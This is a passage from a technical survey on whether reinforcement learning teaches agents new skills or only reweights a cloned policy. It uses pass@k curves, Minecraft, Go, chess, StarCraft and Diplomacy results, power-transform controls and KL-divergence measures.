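Cai and colleagues tried to train models to solve problems they had been failing. In each of three rounds, they sorted the training problems by difficulty, using 256 attempts per problem. They picked 10 that the model rarely solved and 10 that it had just failed to solve, and trained it on a stronger model's worked solutions to these 20. Then they ran RL on problems of suitable difficulty. Averaged over five models and three sets of mathematics problems, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

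So a gap at large *k* is achievable, but RL alone didn't produce this one, because learning from worked solutions is imitation. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model raises the whole pass@k curve, although the model they tested had learned from far more than a few dozen demonstrations. Cai's result is consistent with a few demonstrations making success possible and RL then making it common. The equivalent for a game agent would be to add a few expert games in positions that the clone never wins, and then resume RL.

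### Varying the depth of interaction

A mathematics problem takes one long answer, but a game agent acts, sees what happens, and acts again. Extra attempts can't replace the ability to act again within an attempt, so *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most *T* rounds of interaction. In the paper's example, an agent is asked the nationality of a film's director. If it has to look everything up, it must search for the director and then for that person's nationality. With *T* = 1 it can't make the second search, however many times it starts again. With *T* = 0 the measure is the same as ordinary pass@k.

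Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with RL on 200 questions that it could answer by searching a small collection of paragraphs. They then gave the original and RL models 64 attempts at each of 300 test problems, with up to five rounds of search when the model had the search tool. The table shows how many problems out of 100 each model solved at least once.

| Type of problem | Original model | RL model | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
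|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the sequential questions (last row), the RL model did slightly worse with one attempt (33.5 against 36.3 percent) but better with 64. This is the opposite of the pattern in mathematics, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent can do.

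The count is too small to support that conclusion by itself. If each of the six problems gained or lost had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur 22 percent of the time. Six of the mathematics problems, which were not used in the RL training, were also gained or lost. Pooling the two kinds of search question gives 10 gained and 2 lost, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. That is better evidence, but nobody planned the pooling in advance.

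Each "gained" problem is also uncertain. An original model with a 1 percent success rate on a problem would fail all 64 attempts more than half the time, and 64 failures are compatible with a rate as high as 4.6 percent. The RL model needs only one success in 64 attempts to count as having solved the problem. The working definition used here requires a new skill to be reliable, which these counts don't establish.

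The results along the *T* axis also suggest sharpening. Both models stopped improving noticeably after two rounds of search, so RL did not teach longer chains of searches. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to reweighting, in which RL moved probability towards search strategies that the original model already used and that more often led to a correct answer. Reweighting is compatible with a higher count at *k* = 64, because it can raise a success rate from 0.5 percent to 5 percent.

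The study's clearest difference is between RL and imitation. Zhai and colleagues also trained the original model to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 questions. On the sequential questions, RL solved nine problems that imitation did not, and imitation solved one that RL did not. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. Narrow imitation can evidently also reduce variety more than RL does. In 64 attempts at a question, the model trained by imitation used about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 for the RL model.

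### Minecraft agents before and after RL

Minecraft, a survival game set in a randomly generated world, suits this kind of test because progress towards a diamond has clear milestones. The player collects wood and makes planks, sticks and a crafting table. The player then makes a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore, and an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

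Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained a network to infer Minecraft players' actions from video, used it to label about 70,000 hours of online footage, and trained a general clone to imitate the labelled actions. They trained this clone further on videos of the start of the game to produce an "early-game" clone. They then ran RL for about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 to learn a simulation of the game from 2,541 hours of recorded play. They cloned the players' actions and then ran RL entirely inside the simulation. They tested their own agents and VPT's clones over 1,000 hour-long episodes each.

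| Agent | Length of episode | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, early-game clone | 60 minutes | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VPT, RL from that clone | 10 minutes | over 80% | almost 20% |
| VPT, RL from scratch | 10 minutes | near 0% | near 0% |
| Dreamer 4, clone | 60 minutes | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Dreamer 4, RL from that clone | 60 minutes | 29.0% | 0.7% |

The VPT results are strong evidence of a new skill. The early-game clone did not even make a wooden pickaxe in 1,000 hours of play, so its rate was below about 0.3 percent per hour. After RL, the agent made an iron pickaxe in most ten-minute episodes. The comparison is slightly inexact because Baker and colleagues ran RL on a smaller network than their main clone, and the clone's rates may come from a network of a different size. A gap this large would probably remain if the networks were the same size.

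RL seems to have built this skill one step at a time. When Baker and colleagues started RL from the general clone, the agent learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces but never learned to smelt the ore into ingots. They suspect the general clone was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had the materials. The agent trained from the early-game clone did learn to smelt. Neither clone could complete the full sequence without RL, but how far RL got depended on which clone it started from, as one would expect if an agent must sometimes take a new step by chance before RL can reinforce it.

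RL can also erase behavior that has not yet earned a reward. Baker and colleagues normally penalized the RL policy for moving away from the clone. Without the penalty, the agent obtained only the four items the clone could already make: logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. RL had probably erased the beginnings of later skills while improving the early ones. Loss of variety can therefore stop RL from finding the next skill, so it matters even if the only goal is for the final agent to succeed in one attempt.

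Dreamer 4's improvement looks more like sharpening, at least up to the iron pickaxe. Its clone made one in 16.9 percent of episodes, so it would succeed at least once in ten episodes 84 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the RL agent. With 25 episodes, both figures are about 99 percent or higher. RL barely changed success rates on the early milestones, which the clone already reached nearly every time. It also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes.

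The diamond results are harder to classify. The RL agent found a diamond in 7 of its 1,000 episodes, and the clone found none. If the two were equally good, the RL agent would have all seven successes less than 1 percent of the time, so the improvement is probably real. However, the RL agent also had more opportunities, because it made an iron pickaxe in 290 episodes and the clone in 169. If both agents were equally likely to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe, the RL agent would still have all seven successes about 4 percent of the time. RL probably improved the search for diamonds itself, though a success rate of 0.7 percent is hardly reliable. The clone may also have been able to find diamonds occasionally, since a clone with a true success rate of 0.2 percent would find none in 1,000 episodes 14 percent of the time. Running the clone for 10,000 episodes would do much more to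 settle the question than further tests of the RL agent.

A third comparison is RL from scratch, which shows what the reward can teach without imitation. In VPT, the agent trained this way learned almost nothing and never collected logs reliably. Collecting one log with mouse and keyboard takes about 60 consecutive attack actions, which random play will almost never produce. Yet *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that Dreamer 3, an earlier system in the same series, learned to find diamonds from scratch without human data. According to Hafner and colleagues, Dreamer 3 had simplified crafting actions, so it did not have to drag items around menus. RL can therefore teach the whole chain without imitation when the actions are easy to explore. In VPT's harder version, the clone's behavior got RL started, but the clone did not have the finished skill.

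### Variety inside AlphaGo's search

AlphaGo shows a similar trade-off between one attempt and many. Without search, its RL network was much stronger than its supervised network. The RL network won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that simulated 100,000 games for every move. Earlier supervised networks had won 11 percent. But AlphaGo's supervised network worked better than the RL network in its tree search. Silver and colleagues attributed this to the variety of moves that humans consider.

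Tree search resembles making many attempts and having a judge choose among them, because it tries several moves, evaluates what follows, and keeps the best. A good move therefore helps even if the network ranks it fifth. A network that puts 98 percent of its probability on one move plays very well when that move is right, but when it is wrong, the search uses most of its early simulations on it. The supervised network loses to the reinforcement-learned one when each plays a single sampled move, but does better when the search can choose among its suggestions, much like two pass@k curves that cross.

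Search is only roughly comparable to pass@k. Pass@k counts a success if any attempt succeeds, while a search must also identify the good move, and its simulations are not independent. The RL network may also have still ranked the alternatives well but given them all too little probability. One could test this by raising the RL network's temperature until its moves were as varied as the supervised network's, then running the search again. If the search still did better with the supervised network, RL had lost information about which alternatives were good.

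A network trained with RL can still guide search well. AlphaGo Zero's network learned entirely from self-play, and the program that used it to guide search was much stronger than the network alone.

### What games add to the test

The difficulty of a game depends on the opponent, whereas a mathematics problem is the same on every attempt. A clone playing against a copy of itself wins about half of its decisive games, so after ten of them it has almost certainly won at least once. Pass@k over whole games is therefore useless against an equal opponent. It works better on narrower tasks, such as winning a particular endgame against a strong engine. Neither policy should have trained against that opponent, because the RL policy may otherwise have learned only to exploit its habits.

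Self-play also makes RL less dependent on what the agent can already do. When a language model is trained with GRPO, all its attempts at a hard problem may fail, which leaves GRPO without a training signal. In self-play, every decisive game has a winner whose moves RL can reinforce, so the signal is steady, though noisy, at any level of skill.

Luck inflates pass@k, much as guessing does in mathematics. An opponent that throws away 2 percent of its games has an 87 percent chance of losing at least one of 100 games to almost anyone. In Minecraft, VPT's early-game clone obtained cobblestone in 6.9 percent of episodes without ever making a pickaxe, the tool normally needed to mine it. Hafner and colleagues attribute such finds to exploding monsters and loot chests. Counting only items would wrongly suggest that the clone had learned to mine cobblestone. Researchers can avoid this error by recording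 how the agent succeeded or by requiring it to succeed in several different random worlds.

Long episodes cause the opposite error, because a clone that can do every part of a task may almost never complete the whole task. Suppose a task has twelve steps, and the clone completes each one half the time once it has completed the steps before. It finishes the task once in 4,096 attempts on average, so a test of 1,000 attempts will probably find no success. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 90 percent, the agent finishes the task 28 percent of the time. RL has only made twelve familiar steps more dependable, but an evaluator could mistake the improvement for a new skill.

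Restarting the game partway through separates these cases. If the researcher saves the game after each completed step and gives the same clone ten tries at the next, the clone completes all twelve steps 99 percent of the time, in at most 120 short attempts. A step where it fails every try is the place to look for a new skill. In Minecraft, this test would mean giving VPT's general clone a furnace, fuel and iron ore, and counting how often it smelts an ingot. Researchers should report pass@k both from the beginning and from a saved position, since the two measure different things.

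Restarts may also better match the conditions of RL training. Dreamer 4's imagined episodes began from moments in recorded human games, which could include moments when the player already had an iron pickaxe. The agent could therefore practice finding diamonds during RL even though the clone rarely reached that stage by itself. A test that always starts with an empty inventory underestimates what was available to learn from during RL.

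A clone may lack behavior that its human demonstrators had. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) study this problem in robotics in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*. In their definition, a policy covers the demonstrators' actions with parameter γ if, in every situation, it gives each action at least γ times the demonstrators' probability. When γ is small, the policy may need about 1/γ times as many samples as the demonstrators to produce one of their actions. With γ = 0.01, a move that experts play once in 20 games could appear only once in 2,000 of the clone's games.

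Ordinary cloning does not guarantee any useful γ. If experts play a strong move 2 percent of the time in a position that appears 30 times in the recorded games, there is a 55 percent chance that the move never appears in the data. A clone that copies the recorded frequencies exactly will then give it zero probability. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, with too few demonstrations, such a clone can leave out actions it needs to match the demonstrators, and that even unlimited practice with the clone's own actions may not reveal them. A neural network's softmax never gives exactly zero, but the probability may be small enough to have the same effect in practice.

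Their remedy is to train the clone on the range of behavior the demonstrators might plausibly have had, given the limited data. The resulting policy stays close to ordinary cloning where it has many examples and tries a wider range of actions where it has few. In their robotics experiments, this made later RL more effective without making the policy perform worse before RL.

A remaining gap between the curves therefore shows that a skill is new to the clone, though not necessarily to the people in the recordings. If the RL policy wins an endgame that the clone lost 1,000 times, the human players may have known how to win it but had too few chances to show it. Searching the recorded games for the same endgame can sometimes settle this. A different clone of the same games, trained to keep more variety, might also have won the endgame within the budget.

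## How much reweighting the cloned policy can explain

If a clone succeeds once in 100 attempts, RL may only have made that success more frequent. Researchers can test this without RL by changing how often the clone makes each of its existing choices and measuring how much stronger it becomes. If the clone wins 40 percent of its games, the reweighted clone 60 percent and the RL policy 70 percent, reweighting has recovered two thirds of RL's gain.

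The weights must be restricted, because unrestricted weights can explain any RL policy. If each move's weight is the RL policy's probability divided by the clone's, reweighting the clone reproduces the RL policy exactly. The usual controls restrict either the form of the weights or the moves the agent may consider, and most of them use outside information about which moves are good.

| Control | What it uses besides the clone |
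|---|---|
| Low temperature, or power transform | One number, the exponent |
| Best-of-*n* selection | A judge that scores the candidates |
| Cloning only winning games | The results of the recorded games |
| Rejection fine-tuning (imitating the policy's own successes) | The results of the policy's own attempts |
| Search limited to the clone's moves | The rules of the game and a value function |

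### One exponent for every position

The power transform raises all the clone's probabilities in a position to the same exponent α and rescales them to sum to one:

*p*_α(*a*|*s*) = *p*(*a*|*s*)^α / Σ_*b* *p*(*b*|*s*)^α.

For single moves this is the same as sampling at temperature 1/α. An exponent above 1 concentrates the policy on moves that are already likely, and one between 0 and 1 spreads it out. Neither changes the order of the moves. Suppose the clone chooses among three moves, the best of which is its second choice, and RL makes that move the favorite:

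| | Move A | Move B (best) | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Clone, α = 0.5 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |
| Clone, α = 2 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Clone, α = 4 | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
| RL policy | 15% | 80% | 5% |

Raising α above 1 makes the clone play B, the best move, less often. No positive exponent raises B's probability above one third or makes it the most probable move. This allows a quick check without fitting α, in which both policies always play their most probable move. If the RL policy still does better, no positive exponent applied move by move can account for the difference.

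### Fitting the exponent to an RL policy

One way to fit α is to minimize the KL divergence of the RL policy from the transformed clone. Writing *q* for the RL policy's probabilities, this is

Σ_*a* *q*(*a*|*s*) ln[*q*(*a*|*s*) / *p*_α(*a*|*s*)],

averaged over positions from the RL policy's games. It is lowest when the transformed clone gives the RL policy's moves the highest average log-probability. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) proves that the log-probability of a series of choices is strictly concave in the inverse temperature, which is α here. The fit therefore has at most one best value, and a simple search will find it. If the RL policy always plays the clone's favorite, the best α is infinite.

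The other way is a regression. Taking logarithms gives ln *p*_α(*a*|*s*) = α ln *p*(*a*|*s*) − ln *Z*(*s*), where *Z*(*s*) is the sum in the transform's denominator. Since *Z*(*s*) is the same for every move in a position, subtracting the position's average log-probability removes it. With *x* for the clone's centered log-probabilities and *y* for the RL policy's, the slope is

α = Σ*xy* / Σ*x*²,

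and *R*² gives the share of the variation in *y* that the exponent explains.

An exponent reported without a measure of fit is close to meaningless. In the three-move example, the KL fit gives α = 0.15. The transformed clone then plays the moves 36, 33 and 31 percent of the time, and the divergence falls only from 0.53 to 0.48 nats. The regression gives α = 1.01 with an *R*² of 0.11. The first result implies that RL flattened the policy and the second that RL left it almost unchanged, but RL actually concentrated the policy on a different move. If RL had applied an exact power transform, both methods would return the same α and *R*² would be 1.

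The KL fit and the regression give different results because the KL fit weights moves by how often the RL policy plays them, while the regression counts every move equally. A real chess position has dozens of hopeless moves, and their tiny, noisy probabilities can dominate the regression. Leaving out moves whose probability under the clone is below some threshold, such as 0.001, helps.

The exponent should also be the same in all positions. With a separate exponent for each position, the transform fits too easily. For example, a change from 60/40 to 90/10 between two moves is an exact power transform with α = 5.4. But a single exponent can fail just because RL had different effects in different positions. In chess, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found that RL amplified already preferred moves on easy puzzles but brought out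 ones that had been nearly absent on hard puzzles.

The transform can have a different effect on whole sequences than on single moves. Suppose a clone plays A with probability 0.6 and then chooses evenly among ten continuations, or plays B with probability 0.4 and always continues the same way. Applying α = 2 to single moves lowers B's share to 31 percent, but applying it to complete sequences raises B's share to 82 percent, because B's one sequence is much more likely than any of A's ten. The sequence version can therefore change which first move is most likely without anything evaluating the moves.

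Language-model researchers have used this version to challenge the need for RL. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that approximate sampling from a base model's power distribution over whole answers matched, and sometimes beat, an RL-trained model on single-attempt accuracy. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) argues that existing samplers don't reproduce that distribution faithfully, so it is unclear whether the distribution itself explains the results. Game agents add a further difficulty because the opponent chooses half of the sequence.

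### A clone stronger than the players it copied

The chess clones in *Transcendence*, from 2024, are the clearest case of a gain from temperature alone. The two weaker clones, trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and 1300 respectively, outplayed those players when Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.001, which nearly always selects the most probable move. The networks learned from text records of games on the server Lichess, without access to the board or the players' ratings. Zhang and colleagues estimated each clone's rating from 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish.

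The improvement came from a small number of positions. In 100 games by the network with the 1000 ceiling, sampling at low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per decision, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that a majority vote removes occasional blunders. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6 to 29.6 percent.

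Zhang and colleagues prove that a clone sampled at low temperature outperforms its best teacher if and only if always playing the clone's most probable move would too. This condition holds when the clone imitates a player who knows the right move but sometimes picks at random, or a group of players who are each expert in different positions and play randomly elsewhere. It can fail when players share a mistake. If 60 percent of them take a poisoned pawn, the clone will take it nearly every time at low temperature.

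Zhang and colleagues suspect that the network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 failed to outplay them because those games contained less variety in common positions. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated one with random errors added, but a 1500-rated player doesn't play like a 2000-rated one with random errors. They describe the effect as removing errors and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Even at the lowest temperature, the weakest network's move differed from Stockfish's first choice about 70 percent of the time. Many of those moves were probably fine, but where the network's most probable move was a real mistake, lowering the temperature further could not correct it.

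If the clone's sampling temperature is lowered, a fair comparison has to lower the RL policy's too. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) trained agents on human replays of StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players build armies and see only part of the map. At temperature 1, the clone won 84 percent of its games against a strong built-in bot, and an agent improved by RL won 93 percent. Lowering the temperature to 0.8 raised the clone to 88 percent and the RL agent to 98 percent. The gap grew from nine points to ten, so temperature and RL were fixing mostly different problems. If only the clone's temperature had been lowered, temperature would have seemed to explain four of the original nine points.

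### Giving the clone a judge

Best-of-*n* selection draws *n* moves from the clone and plays the one that a judge scores highest. With a perfect judge, the clone from the three-move example plays B whenever B is among the candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ, or 51 percent for two candidates and 97 percent for ten. No exponent could raise B's probability this far, but selection can because the judge's scores add the information that B is good.

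*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) separates the two ingredients in a formula for policies proportional to

*p*(*a*)^α · exp(β*r*(*a*)),

where *r* is a reward and β sets its influence. With β = 0 this is the power transform. With α = 1 it is the best possible policy for an RL objective that trades reward against KL divergence from the clone. If B has a reward of 1 and the other moves 0, B becomes the favorite once β exceeds 0.51. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* uses a planning rule of the same form, with estimated values as the reward and a human clone as *p*.

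In best-of-*n* sampling, a strong judge can supply nearly all the skill. A chess player that draws 200 legal moves at random and lets Stockfish pick one would be almost as strong as Stockfish, because with about 35 legal moves, the draw misses the best one less than 1 percent of the time. So even if best-of-*n* recovers RL's whole gain, that does not by itself show that the clone was nearly as good as the RL policy. The same judge should also choose among random moves, and the clone should get credit only for how much better its candidates do than the random ones. The judge should not be a value function that RL produced, because the control would then include part of the gain it is meant to explain.

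A method from robotics can help separate the gain from selecting among a cloned policy's actions from the gain from new actions. In *From Prior to Pro*, Sun and Song (2026) froze a cloned robot policy and trained a small network to add a correction to each proposed action. The robot then sampled several corrected actions and executed the one with the highest estimated value. Sun and Song argue that steering a frozen policy leaves it limited by that policy's failures, while corrections can overcome this limit. Running the robot with selection but without corrections would measure how much of the gain depended on the corrections.

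Setlur and Kumar report that RL solved hard mathematics problems that a model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. RL that rewarded only final answers rarely solved them, but RL that also rewarded progress at intermediate steps solved many. The kind of reward can therefore determine whether RL solves problems that best-of-*n* selection does not. The original model may still have been able to solve some of these problems occasionally, since a model with a 0.3 percent success rate would fail all 256 attempts almost half the time.

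### Imitating only the winners

A clone trained only on the moves of winners learns, in the ideal case,

*p*(*a*|*s*, win) = *p*(*a*|*s*) · P(win|*s*,*a*) / P(win|*s*).

This reweighting is mild, scaling each move's probability in proportion to how often the move led to a win. If B wins 60 percent of the time and A and C win 45 percent, B rises only from 30 to 36 percent, and A remains the most likely move at 45 percent. In an evenly balanced position, no move's probability can more than double, because its win rate can't exceed 1 and the average is 0.5. Mistakes made by the winner also stay in the data.

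Mathieu and colleagues' results show that discarding data hurts performance. The table gives win rates against the same bot at temperature 1. MMR is the rating used to match players, and 3,500 is the threshold for the top 22 percent.

| Training data for the StarCraft clone | Recorded sides of games | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All games, players above 3,500 MMR | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| All games, players above 6,000 | 64,894 | 65% |
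| Wins only, players above 6,000 | 32,447 | 51% |
| All games above 3,500, then wins only above 6,200 | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

Training from scratch on the best players' wins made the clone much worse. Fine-tuning the full clone on such wins made it better, so the control should start from the full clone. Some of the five-point gain may come from selecting strong players rather than wins. Mathieu and colleagues also tried giving a clone the game's result as an input and asking for winning play, but this made no difference. They point out that a win is weak evidence of good play here, because the loser of a professional game would easily beat the winner of a beginners' game.

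Rejection fine-tuning applies the same filter to the policy's own attempts. Repeating it compounds the effect. If the win rates in the example stayed the same, a second round would put B first. The improvement may level off sooner than it does with RL, and sometimes there is no improvement. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to move a chess king between named squares. They added the successes from 1,000 of the policy's own attempts to 1,000 demonstrations, and in another round used 10,000 of each. Neither round gave a measurable improvement over plain cloning. RL on small corrections to the arm's movements didn't help in any of four runs either, so there was no RL gain to explain.

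Both kinds of filtered cloning retrain the network. Because the network uses the same weights for all positions, retraining can change its play in positions that the selected games never reached. This makes filtered cloning a less strict control than best-of-*n* with a frozen clone.

### Search among a clone's orders in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players write orders for all their units and reveal them at the same time. In the "no-press" version used here, players cannot talk. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, and a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders. No program can consider them all, so researchers have used policies cloned from human play to propose candidates.

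*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes SearchBot, an agent built without RL training. Its clone learned from players with above-average ratings. On each turn, SearchBot considered only the clone's most probable combinations of orders, usually five for each unit the player had. It let the clone play out two or three turns of movement after each choice and scored the resulting position with a value function learned from human games. An algorithm called regret matching repeatedly shifted every player's choices towards those that would have done better against the other players' choices.

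Against six copies of an earlier clone called DipNet, Gray and colleagues' clone scored 20.2 percent alone and 51.1 percent with search, where equal players would each score 14.3 percent. A version of DipNet trained with RL scored 18.9 percent. Search helped greatly even when it considered just two candidates per turn, so the clone's top few choices must often have included something much better than what it usually played. The clone with search, called SearchBot, scored 26.6 percent in 116 games against people.

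A search restricted in this way can't find orders that the clone leaves out. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which the agent moved a French army next to Austria's centers. Exactly two of Austria's more than four million possible combinations of orders would trap and destroy the army. Neither was among the agent's candidates, but its human opponent quickly found one.

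Bakhtin and colleagues had the agent search for such orders by taking a promising combination, choosing a random place on the map and changing the orders of the units around it. The agent scored many variations and added the best one to its candidates if it was a clear improvement. In a two-player version of the game, training with these variations raised the final rating from 927 to 1023, while adding random legal orders raised it only to 956. The trained agent later found the Austrian trap without trying variations during play, because its network had learned to propose it. This agent started without human data, so the experiment shows the limit of a network's proposals in general rather than of a human clone's.

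For agents that did start from human games, Bakhtin and colleagues' results let us split the gain into parts. Each agent below used search and played against six SearchBots.

| Value function | Source of proposed orders | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from human games | Clone | 13.9% |
| Trained further with RL | Clone | 25.7% |
| Trained further with RL | Network trained with RL | 36.3% |

About half of the gain came from better evaluation of the orders the clone proposed. The other half required a new network to propose orders, but much of it may also be reweighting. During RL training, these agents' candidate orders always came from the fixed human clone, and the new network learned which of them the search had rated highest.

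Letting RL change the proposals during training made the agent weaker against SearchBots, scoring about 20 percent. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to drift away from human conventions. In a game that needs cooperation, an order can be good solely because other players expect it, so the measured gain depends on the opponents. The same control should be run against several kinds of opponent.

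### Improvement from replays alone

Offline RL trains on a fixed set of recorded games, so the agent cannot discover anything by trying it. Mathieu and colleagues used about 1.4 million human StarCraft II games. Their offline actor-critic agent started from the clone and learned a value function *V* for how the human players' games usually ended. For each recorded action, training then changed the action's log-probability in proportion to

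*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

where *s*′ is the next situation, *r* is the reward and γ slightly discounts later results. The update also took into account how likely the current policy was to make the recorded choice. Actions that led to better situations than expected became more probable. RL adjusted only the type of action and the time until the next one, and the clone still chose units and targets.

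| Agent trained only on replays | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Clone | 1380 |
| Clone fine-tuned on strong players' wins | 1485 |
| Offline actor-critic | 1548 |
| Clone trained with a value function | 1425 |
| The same, with search over sampled actions | 1578 |

RL can evidently improve on a clone without new experience, and it can still combine old experience in new ways. Suppose one player opens well, reaches a certain position and loses, while another opens badly, reaches the same position and wins. A value function learns that the position is promising and gives the good opening credit for reaching it. The agent can then join the first player's opening to the second player's finish, which neither player did. Researchers call this stitching. Mathieu and colleagues cite the inability to stitch as one reason why asking a clone for winning play failed, but they did not measure how much their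 better agents stitched.

The agent can also take single actions that do not appear in the recordings. The game allows about 10²⁶ actions at each step, so the recordings cover almost none of them and the network must generalize, which is risky without practice. When the value function estimated how well the changing policy would do, instead of the human players, the win rate rose at first and then fell as the policy moved away from the data.

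Training with new games has produced much larger gains. The closest comparison is between the original AlphaStar agents. Separate clones for the game's three races, fine-tuned on strong play, were rated 1545, while AlphaStar Final, which added RL in live games, was rated 2968. The gain of about 1,400 points is far too large for the reweighting methods above to explain. But it can't be attributed to new skill alone, because AlphaStar Final also used several orders of magnitude more computing power than the agents trained on replays.

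### Interpreting a leftover gain

A gain that remains after the power transform shows only that a single exponent can't explain all of the improvement. RL may have moved a good action from second place to first, which still counts as sharpening under the working definition. In the three-move example, RL did this with an action the clone already played 30 percent of the time.

What reweighting cannot explain may also be behavior that the original model already had but rarely used. Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, shifted a small language model's weights along the one direction that most strongly affected its output. They found the direction from the model's own answers, without marking any as right or wrong, and used an RL-trained version only to set the size of the shift. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose by 13.8 percentage points, about half of the 26.4 points that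 RL added in 40 steps, and the answers became about four times as long. Such a shift can reorder the model's choices, which a power transform cannot do, even though finding its direction required no reward.

A gap that remains after best-of-*n* is stronger evidence of a new skill, provided the judge is good. To check the judge, the researcher can add the RL policy's move to the clone's candidates. If the judge selects that move and the win rate rises to the RL policy's level, the clone's proposals were the limit. If the judge passes over it, the judge was the limit, and the gap is weak evidence about the clone. The researcher should then repeat the test with more candidates. If the gap closes between 10 and 1,000 candidates, it came from rare moves that the clone could already produce. If it remains at the stated budget, that points to a new skill, at least at the level of single moves.

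## The distance between the trained policy and the cloned policy

The KL divergence between the RL policy and the unadjusted clone measures how far RL moved the policy. Fitting an exponent to the RL policy also uses KL divergence, but compares the policy with an adjusted clone. Measuring the distance from the unadjusted clone requires no judge or further training, and a short calculation gives the smallest distance at which a rare behavior can become common.

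### What each direction detects

Let π₀ be the clone's probabilities in some situation and π the RL policy's. KL divergence has two directions:

KL(RL‖clone) = Σ*ₐ* π(*a*) ln[π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)]

KL(clone‖RL) = Σ*ₐ* π₀(*a*) ln[π₀(*a*)/π(*a*)]

Both measures are zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise. The first averages over the RL policy's choices, so it is large when RL has added behavior the clone rarely showed. The second averages over the clone's choices, so it is large when RL has dropped behavior the clone often showed. In the table, one move's probability changes and the other moves keep their relative shares.

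| Change from clone to RL policy | KL(RL‖clone) | KL(clone‖RL) |
|---|---|---|
| A move rises from 0.01% to 50% | 3.9 nats | 0.7 nats |
| A move falls from 50% to 0.01% | 0.7 nats | 3.9 nats |

Researchers looking for new skills therefore need KL(RL‖clone), which papers often call the reverse KL. The forward KL, KL(clone‖RL), is better for detecting lost variety. The forward KL becomes infinite if the RL policy always plays its most probable move, because the clone gives some probability to other moves. To compare the two directions, researchers should sample moves from both policies.

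### Distance per decision and per game

If the clone splits 60/40 between two moves and the RL policy splits 75/25, KL(RL‖clone) is 0.05 nats for that decision. Over 1,000 such decisions, this modest change adds up to 50 nats, so a typical game by the RL policy is about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, times as likely under the RL policy as under the clone. A distance reported without saying whether it is per decision or per game could therefore mean either a slight change in habit or a completely different way of playing.

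The distance for a whole game is the sum of the distances at the agent's decisions, averaged over games. To measure it, a researcher can:

1. Let the RL policy play many games against a fixed opponent.
2. At each decision, run the frozen clone on the same situation and calculate KL(RL‖clone) over all legal actions.
3. Add the results within each game and average the totals.

The ratio depends only on the agent's own choices, as in the prior-probability test, because the probabilities of the opponent's replies are the same under both policies and cancel.

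Estimates of KL(RL‖clone) should use games played by the RL policy, and estimates of KL(clone‖RL) should use games played by the clone. Other combinations are possible, but they don't measure the distance between the two policies' distributions over whole games. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), for example, describes a training method that pulls a student policy towards a teacher's choices in situations from the student's own games. This suits training because the student gets guidance where it needs it, but as a measurement it would miss anything the student has stopped doing in situations it has learned to avoid.

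Memory also complicates the comparison, because the clone's output depends on what it has stored about the game so far. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), a small StarCraft II study, gave the clone the RL policy's memory at the start of each sequence in one version of the comparison. In another, it ran the clone alongside the RL policy from the beginning, so that the clone formed its own memory. The second version is better for measurement because RL may have changed how the policy encodes the past, and the clone would then misinterpret the RL policy's memory.

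### The smallest distance that makes a rare behavior common

Suppose the clone shows some behavior in a fraction *p*₀ of games and the RL policy shows it in a fraction *p*. Sort all possible games into those with the behavior and those without it. The games with the behavior contribute least to KL(RL‖clone) if RL made all of them more likely by the same factor, *p*/*p*₀. Their contribution is then *p* ln(*p*/*p*₀). The same reasoning applies to the other games, so

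KL(RL‖clone) ≥ *p* ln(*p*/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀)].

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, under which grouping outcomes cannot increase a KL divergence. The table gives the smallest distance needed to raise a behavior's frequency to 90 percent of games.

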